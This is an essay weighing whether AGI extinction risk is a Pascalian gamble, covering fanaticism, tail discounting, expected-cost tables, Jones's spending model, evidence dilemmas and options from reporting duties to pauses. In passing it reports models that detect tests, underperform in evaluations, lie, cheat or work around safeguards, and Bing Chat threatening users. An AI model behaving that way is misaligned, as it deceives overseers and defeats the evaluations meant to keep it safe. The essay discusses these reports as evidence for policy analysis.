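Philosophers call the mugger's logic fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it holds that, for any certain benefit, any nonzero chance of a large enough prize is better. Expected value theory is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. Under that theory, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a trillion lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states a version for disasters, which is closer to the debate about AGI. In that version, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

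Wilkinson (2022), *In defense of fanaticism*, is one of the few philosophical defences of this view. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life by buying malaria nets or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might allow infinitely many happy lives, but its chance of success could be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Expected value theory favours the research. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

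These experiments suggest that people may dismiss a 1 percent risk from AGI too easily, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to dismiss a risk of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results than accepting it. If we reject it, the best choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, although nobody can affect their lives now. Opponents of fanaticism would also sometimes have to rank two options one way even though they know they would rank them differently if they learned more.

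### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws the opposite lesson from Pascal's mugging. People who maximise expected utility can, with high probability, end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Monton therefore recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which lets Pascal refuse the mugger. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

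The difficulty is deciding which probabilities count as "very small". *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more just because it is small, since people routinely guard against such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is below one in a million per flight. Pilots still rehearse for engine failures, and most passengers are glad that they do. The essay gives 1 in 10 billion as a reasonable candidate for dismissal and 1 in 100 as definitely not one.

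The effect of a simple threshold also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance of causing extinction could divide that chance by date, place and method until every scenario fell below one in a million, and then ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a fix called tail discounting. It sets an outcome aside, except to break ties, only if the total chance of anything at least that bad (or, for good outcomes, at least that good) is below the threshold. A 1 percent chance of extinction would then keep its full weight however finely it was divided.

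The repaired rule still gives odd results near the threshold. Creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would be at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either back to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring tiny probabilities. Evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one from another, so people sometimes have good reason to round them down to zero. This is a sensible answer to the mugger, since Pascal has no evidence that favours one in 10 quadrillion over one in 10 quintillion. It is less useful to someone who wants to ignore AGI, because they would first have to show that the probability is tiny, and coarse evidence makes that harder too.

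### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of handling tiny probabilities has a serious cost. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8 percent, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 exchanges the number of years is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance of getting them is

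0.999^50,000 < 1 in 10²¹.

The person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every exchange reckless, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for reckless people. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person would therefore prefer the gamble to any prize it can pay, and after winning would want to trade the prize for another go. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, which brings back Pascal's wager.

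A timid person refuses one of the exchanges, and so gives up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The most natural justification is that value has an upper limit and the ticket is already close to it. But then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be worth almost nothing because life had once gone very well in distant galaxies. An upper limit can also lead people to take long shots. In a utopia with a happy history, almost nothing could improve the world further. So its citizens might give up a benefit to everyone alive for one that would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past were true.

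The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Someone who also preferred the first ticket to the last could pay for a series of exchanges and end up with the ticket they started with.

Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox unsolved. Taking a 1 percent chance of extinction seriously doesn't require solving the paradox, since expected value theory and a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million both give that chance its full weight.

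### Is AGI a Pascalian gamble?

Bengio replied to the comparison with Pascal's wager by saying that the probability is not negligible, and many people who work in AI safety agree. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. The writer's own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

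The table shows the effect of lowering the probability while keeping the earlier values: eight billion people, a million dollars per life and no value for future generations. The research programme costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, while the restriction costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Benefit of the research programme | Benefit of the restriction |
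|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $8 trillion (passes) | $80 trillion (passes) |
| 1% | 80 million | $800 billion (passes) | $8 trillion (fails) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $8 billion (passes) | $80 billion (fails) |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $8,000 (fails) | $80,000 (fails) |

The research is therefore justified at a risk of one in ten thousand, even if we count only people now alive. At one in ten billion, eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only $800,000.

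Supporters of a policy that fails can justify it only by counting future generations. The restriction would pass at a probability of one in ten thousand if extinction meant the loss of a trillion lives, which is about the number of people born over 10,000 years with a steady population of eight billion and lifespans of 80 years. The research programme would pass at one in ten billion only if extinction meant the loss of a million billion lives, or about ten million years of births at the same rate.

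It is legitimate to count future people, since extinction would prevent their lives. But unlike the number of people alive now, the number who could live in the future is unknown. An advocate can therefore make up for any probability, however small, by assuming more future people, just as the mugger did by raising the stakes. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a new version of the mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

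When probabilities are this small, it is also hard to know which action helps. Delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child the stranger conceives, with enormous consequences, good or bad. Nobody can show that an action's one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving humanity outweighs its equally remote chance of dooming it.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use the argument from future generations to guide policy, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

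### The chance that one effort makes the difference

A sceptic can accept a 1 percent risk of extinction and still call work on it Pascalian. One reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* commented that a typical person's influence on the risk might be vanishingly small even if the risk is not. Suppose the $1 billion research programme pays 1,000 researchers who contribute equally. If the risk is 1 percent, the programme lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000, so each researcher lowers it by 1 in 10 million. Each researcher's effect is below the one-in-a-million threshold, but it would still save 800 lives in expectation at a cost of $1 million.

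Many worthwhile activities have this structure. In an election with tens of millions of voters, one vote may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and one careful inspection rarely prevents a building from collapsing. If everyone ignored such small contributions, nobody would vote or inspect buildings. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* therefore suggests taking a risk seriously if its probability is at least one in a million under some reasonable way of dividing up the effort. The researchers meet this test because the probability for their programme as a whole is at least that high.

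The comparison is less reassuring when nobody knows whether the whole effort works. Airlines can use decades of crash records to check whether training and maintenance make flying safer. Researchers have no such record for preventing extinction from AI, so it is an assumption that the programme removes a hundredth of the risk. A commenter on the essay proposes that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence. On this view, people should act on a one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical data about asteroids, but should be wary of one that somebody has more or less made up. The essay's author would rather lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then act on the result.

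The optimiser's curse is another reason to lower the estimate. When people compare many projects and choose the one with the highest estimated value, they tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated. The less evidence they have, the larger the likely error. A funder should therefore expect a speculative safety project to achieve less than the best estimate suggests.

### The opposite mistake

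Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, accuses some sceptics of reversing Pascal's wager by refusing to prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance that it will not come. He compares this to leaving a space heater next to the curtains because "there's no guarantee that it will burn your house down". Byrnes was answering a sceptic who had pointed out that AI progress might stall, as it has before. He agrees that it might, but thinks nobody should be 95 percent sure that AGI is more than 30 years away.

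This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty before preparing, but it is less effective against someone who has weighed the odds and found them low. Moving a heater is also easy, so the comparison supports easy preparations much better than demanding ones.

### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations all need a single probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has good grounds for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. A government that accepts only a range, such as 0 to 10 percent, still has several ways to choose a policy.

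A decision-maker can average the range of estimates and calculate an expected value as usual. This is simple, but it treats an average of guesses the same as a probability based on a thousand accidents.

Many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. One way to build it into a decision is to judge each policy by whichever probability in the plausible range gives it the worst expected outcome. Maximin is harsher, since it ignores probabilities and judges each policy by its worst possible outcome.

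The government might instead look for a policy that does tolerably well across the range, even if it is not the best at any point.

The invented example below shows how these rules can lead to different choices. Extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, and its probability is either 0 or 10 percent. Research costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk, inspecting AI companies costs 22 and removes half, and halting development costs 45 and removes nine-tenths. Each entry is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss, so lower is better.

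| Policy | If the risk is 0 | If the risk is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 91 | 46 |
| Inspection | 22 | 72 | 47 |
| Halt | 45 | 55 | 50 |

A government that gives the two probabilities equal weight chooses research. An ambiguity-averse government chooses the halt, because its figure of 55 is the lowest in the 10 percent column. A government that will accept any policy within 25 points of the best under either probability chooses inspection, which is at most 21 points worse than the best policy, while research could be 36 points worse and the halt 44.

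These rules all require judgement. If the government gives the 10 percent risk a weight of 60 percent instead of 50, averaging favours the halt. If the top of the range is 5 percent instead of 10, the ambiguity-averse choice changes from the halt to research, so whoever sets the upper limit largely decides the policy. A government that tolerated a shortfall of only 15 points would find no acceptable policy. Looking for a tolerable policy is still attractive for AGI, because people who disagree about the probability may still agree on a policy.

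### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has turned these questions into a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 a person.

This is more than US annual output of about $85,000 a person. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year to avoid it could make sense. For comparison, Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response. Jones does not claim this was the right amount.

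The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore models people who divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x*. They choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, with *c* + *x* = *y*

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts the future. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as safety spending rises:

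δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

In the main version, the initial risk, δ₀, is 1 percent and the danger comes after ten years. Half the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best spending level falls to 8.3 percent, and if only a fifth of the risk is removable, it falls to 5.9 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations. Including one generation as large as the present population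 raises the main figure to 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1 percent of GDP. It was to spend at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and nothing in 33 percent. The initial risk was drawn evenly from 0 to 2 percent, so only one run in twenty used a risk below 0.1 percent. The averages are informative for someone who already thinks the risk is around 1 percent, but they should not persuade a sceptic who thinks it is far lower.

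With the other main inputs unchanged, optimal spending in the model is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent. It is also zero at a risk of 1 percent if spending is only a fifth as effective.

The research programme in the earlier table passed at a risk of one in ten thousand, where Jones's main inputs would justify no spending at all. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main version, the first $1 billion spent in an economy the size of America's would remove only about 1/80,000 of the risk. The programme is assumed to remove a hundredth of it for the same price, about 800 times as much. Jones's figure may be too pessimistic for the first projects, since funders can start with the most promising ones, and a hundredth may be far too optimistic. Nobody has measured either. Jones's formula multiplies the size of the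 risk by the effectiveness of spending, so evidence that safety research works could change the budget as much as evidence that AGI is dangerous.

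## Can precaution wait for better evidence, and what does it cost?

A government that finds the present evidence too weak could wait for more. Within a few years, researchers may know whether AI progress has stalled and whether safety work is effective. Waiting is sensible if that evidence will arrive early enough to act on and if acting now is expensive. People who fear AGI often doubt that the evidence will arrive in time, while critics of precaution emphasise the expense of acting now.

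### Why the evidence is slow

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government risks acting either too early or too late. They warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but they do not recommend a particular way to resolve the dilemma.

Early action can go wrong when the technology changes. Some existing rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a very capable model could stay under the threshold.

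Waiting is risky because tests poorly predict how a model will behave in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models now also distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Outsiders know even less than developers because companies keep much of their training data and many test results private.

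Laws also take time to pass. If a law takes two years and METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will be able to complete tasks about a hundred times as long by the time the law passes.

### The case for a high standard of proof

Many policymakers and researchers would still demand strong evidence before governments impose binding rules. California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, called for regulation based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more limited position in 2024, arguing that the risks addressed by highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

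In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) defends slow standards of evidence despite being very worried about extinction from AI. Courts exclude rumours that might be true, because the likely alternative is a state with more freedom to punish people it finds inconvenient. Science has similarly strict rules about evidence, so that people who start with different beliefs can still agree on the results. Cotra expects governments that relaxed these rules to be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI regulation.

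This caution can cause long delays. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. AI may allow far less time. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

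Cotra fears that such slow methods could get people killed, but still hopes scientists will reach a consensus in time to justify serious technical standards. Researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards, and rapid progress in AI could also speed up agreement. The consensus would almost certainly be weaker than the one on tobacco and lung cancer. Cotra thinks there is "a shot" at it but doesn't say how likely it is, and the case for waiting depends heavily on that likelihood.

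### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from collecting it. Existing evidence is mostly about harms that have already happened, are easy to measure, or are in companies' interest to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Companies also have a reason not to document dangers, since opposing lawyers could use the records in court.

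Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of the second kind. Developers would register their most capable models, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. By their count, the European Union had nine of the measures fully in place in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had one each.

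One objection is that this paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Another objection is that reporting duties would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

Their argument is convincing for a duty to report, and it is compatible with Bommasani's position because such a duty does not commit policymakers to much. They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing five members' industry affiliations in the article. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not refute the group's argument.

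However, reporting can only reveal what companies know, so it cannot show whether a safety method will work on superintelligence if nobody knows.

### Answers that may come too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people are in this position. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in *TIME*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. He does not claim precision for this figure, which reflects several basic disputes about the future and safety of AI. He expects these disputes to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and concludes that AI development should be paused now.

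Irving explained his doubts about safety methods in a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. All the evidence about these methods comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and Irving expects a marked change once models surpass their human supervisors. He recalls a smaller surprise with Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind. Researchers had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Developers can correct such a failure, but they might not get a second chance if a superintelligence fails.

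The institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Google DeepMind's safety researchers are more hopeful about learning in time, and plan to test each method on weaker systems first. Sparrow's poems are a reason for caution about that plan, but they are weak evidence about what will happen above human level.

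Irving's essay makes a good case against waiting for certainty. The case for an immediate pause is weaker, because the same uncertainty applies to whether a pause would work. To the extent that the 50 percent figure reflects ignorance, it is also a poor input for a calculation.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose that a government can act now at a cost *c*, or wait and act only if convincing evidence arrives. Acting now is worth the cost if

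*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*eL*

As before, *p* is the probability of the danger and *L* is the loss. The share of the danger that early action removes, earlier called *r*, is now *e*. The new term, *q*, is the chance that convincing evidence arrives in time if the danger is real.

The factor (1 − *q*) comes from the model's assumption that a government with timely evidence can remove the whole danger. Under that assumption, early action helps only when the evidence comes too late.

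As an example, take a 1 percent risk of extinction and the earlier loss of $8,000 trillion, which counts only people now alive. If there is an even chance of timely evidence and early action removes a tenth of the danger, it is worth up to

0.01 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion = $4 trillion.

The table shows how this limit changes with *q* and *e*.

| Share of danger removed (*e*) | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% | *q* = 99% |
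|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.2 trillion | $4 trillion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $720 billion | $400 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.1% | $72 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion | $800 million |

A $1 billion research programme is worth starting now in every case except the bottom-right one. The $10 trillion restriction from the earlier examples, which removes a tenth of the danger, is never worth starting early at this level of risk. A $500 billion policy that removes a tenth of the danger is worth its cost unless timely evidence is almost certain. One that removes a hundredth is worth its cost only when timely evidence is unlikely.

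Lowering *q* from 50 to 10 percent less than doubles the value of acting early, but raising it from 50 to 99 percent cuts that value to a fiftieth. Someone who wants to postpone cheap precautions therefore has to be very confident of getting a warning.

Disagreements about scaling affect *q* as well as *p*. Researchers will have years to study nearly human-level systems if AI improves slowly, but perhaps only weeks or months if AI research accelerates as sharply as in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation. The danger may also be greatest where AI improves fastest, so estimating *q* from a typical forecast would be a mistake.

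The model assumes that late action would remove the whole danger, but it may not, because institutions take years to build. If late action removes only half, early action in the example is worth up to $6 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The model also treats *c* as a fixed sum, although a government can recover some of the cost by dropping a policy when the danger recedes. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that early action will make things worse, in which case *e* is negative.

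The model also treats *q* as fixed, but Casper and colleagues' main point is that policy can change it. Suppose that reporting duties raise the chance of timely evidence by one percentage point. With the same risk and loss, and if governments respond effectively, this is worth

0.01 × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion = $800 billion.

Even if the true gain were a hundredth of that, or $8 billion, it would cover the cost of a lot of paperwork. All these figures depend on guesses about *p*, *q* and *e*, so they are better for comparing policies than for setting a budget.

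### The people who would die waiting

The largest possible cost of delay is the benefit that AGI would have brought sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AGI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. It would save as many in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

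If AGI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. A short delay is therefore easy to justify if it greatly improves safety, but not if it hardly changes the risk.

Nick Bostrom has examined this trade-off from two moral standpoints. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that each year of delay in developing advanced technology and settling space would prevent an enormous number of happy future lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that a utilitarian who counts future people equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

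In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and argues that, for them, developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026), adapting the title of a well-known book about AI risk.

In his simplest model, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if the risk of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent. The potential gain has to be huge for this to hold. Someone with 40 years left to live, offered a 3 percent chance of survival, would break even only if survivors lived for

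40 / 0.03 ≈ 1,300 years.

Bostrom's more complicated models allow for further safety progress, and for the possibility that people value each extra year less as their lives get longer. He still finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting, though he does not present a 97 percent risk as acceptable. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

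Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. People also care about more than their own life expectancy. Parents may want their children to have long lives, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that a complete judgement would have to include factors he set aside, such as the case for minimising existential risk. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they differ over which people to count.

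These lost benefits are as speculative as the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never reach AGI cannot object that a pause would delay AGI's cure for ageing. For that person, a pause would mean losing more modest improvements in AI.

Irving thinks even those losses would be tolerable. Businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have, so he expects existing models would keep producing economic growth even if training stopped for ten years. He admits that better models would do more and probably cost less. His argument is a good answer to fears of economic collapse but a weak one to Bostrom, because existing models are unlikely to stop people from ageing.

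### Other costs of precaution

Precaution could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow down everyone except a favoured firm. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. But Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could concentrate power too, by turning a state's modest military lead into a decisive one or letting whoever controls the best AI get around courts and legislatures. A fair comparison would weigh the regulator's power against that of an unregulated company or state.

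Work on AGI takes some attention from present harms, but how much depends on the policy. Incident reports and whistleblower protections could expose a biased police system as well as a dangerous model, whereas negotiating a treaty on superintelligence would do little about biased policing.

Restrictions might even raise the risk of extinction, a form of Sunstein's objection that precautions create their own dangers. If only careful companies stop, careless ones may build AGI first. A pause in training could also make later progress more abrupt. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the same budget would buy about 7.6 times as much after a five-year pause. Developers might then skip the intermediate systems they had hoped to test their methods on.

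A precaution that prevents small accidents but not a large one can also remove useful warnings. The first serious failure may then involve a more powerful system, and people may be less prepared for it. This is a good reason to report near misses and study failures in controlled settings, but not to leave out safeguards, since nobody can count on the first accident being small.

### From research to a pause

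The possible responses differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government can reverse them.

| Response | Cost | Reversibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safety and forecasting | Low | Easy to stop | Results may not apply to stronger AI |
| Reporting duties and audits | Low to moderate | Fairly easy to repeal | Companies may report little of value |
| Safeguards triggered by measured capabilities | Low until triggered | Fairly easy to adjust | Tests may miss the danger |
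| Pause by one company | High for that company | Easy to end | Rivals may continue |
| International pause | Very high | Hard to arrange and perhaps to end | Countries must verify compliance |

Companies use their best AI internally before anyone outside sees it. Chan and colleagues find that current laws either do not adequately cover this internal use in AI research or do not specify what companies must measure. To fill this gap, they suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help economists estimate whether automated research would accelerate or slow down. Governments could also place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

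*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting that generates evidence.

If-then commitments specify in advance what a developer must do if a model reaches a certain ability. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically include such commitments. Several developers also added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof that the models would help novices make biological weapons, because their tests could not rule it out.

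These commitments depend on accurate tests, but models sometimes underperform during evaluations. Most of the commitments are also voluntary, and there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. A stricter version would require safeguards unless the developer could show that a model was below the threshold. This would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

Chan and colleagues propose preparing stronger measures now and activating them as evidence emerges. Governments could limit how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks, and develop ways to pause particular research projects in data centres. They could also write emergency plans and fund medical defences against engineered diseases. These preparations would cost far less than a pause, and some would be useful even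 if AI never reached AGI. They would also give governments new powers, so Chan and colleagues recommend safeguards against officials abusing them.

The United States moved towards early testing in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The restriction was easy to reverse, but opponents of precaution fear this kind of power, which lets a government make companies withdraw models at its discretion.

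On 30 November, Britain proposed international principles, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented it without claiming that AI was certain to scale. At a parliamentary hearing, he quoted the AI Security Institute's view that how far AI will go in building better AI is "highly uncertain" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The proposal is so far a plan for negotiations, and its cost and effect depend on what countries agree to.

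A pause could begin without a treaty. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single leading company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. This limits the damage if the pause fails, although the company might still lose customers and investors in the meantime. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten company and political leaders could probably bring about a slowdown. These leaders do not all want a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that several AI executives supported a coordinated slowdown in September, while others took offense at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

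### What people who disagree about scaling could accept

Research and reporting duties require the least agreement about how far AI will advance, since they could either document a stall or give warning of an intelligence explosion. They also come closest to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the people they restrict, because they leave companies free to build what they like. Some critics would still object that official monitoring of progress towards AGI lends credibility to a myth. Including present harms in the reports would partly address this objection.

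Safeguards with clear triggers could attract nearly as much support. A sceptic who is sure that AI will never automate AI research should expect very little burden from a rule that applies only after it does. The main worry would be false alarms, because AI has often done better on benchmarks than in real work. A trigger based on several measures, including results inside companies, would reduce that problem.

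People could also agree in advance on what evidence would change the policy. For example, they might choose outside inspections if AI did 80 percent of a company's research with little supervision and progress had become three times as fast, and lighter reporting if neither figure had risen for three years. These thresholds are invented, and negotiators would argue about them, but negotiators wouldn't first have to agree on whether AGI is likely.

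An immediate pause has much narrower appeal. Irving supports it because he thinks decisive evidence will come too late, while someone who hopes AGI will cure a fatal disease may prefer to take the risk. Hattiangadi and colleagues might welcome a pause because they believe the race to AGI damages the climate even if nobody builds AGI.
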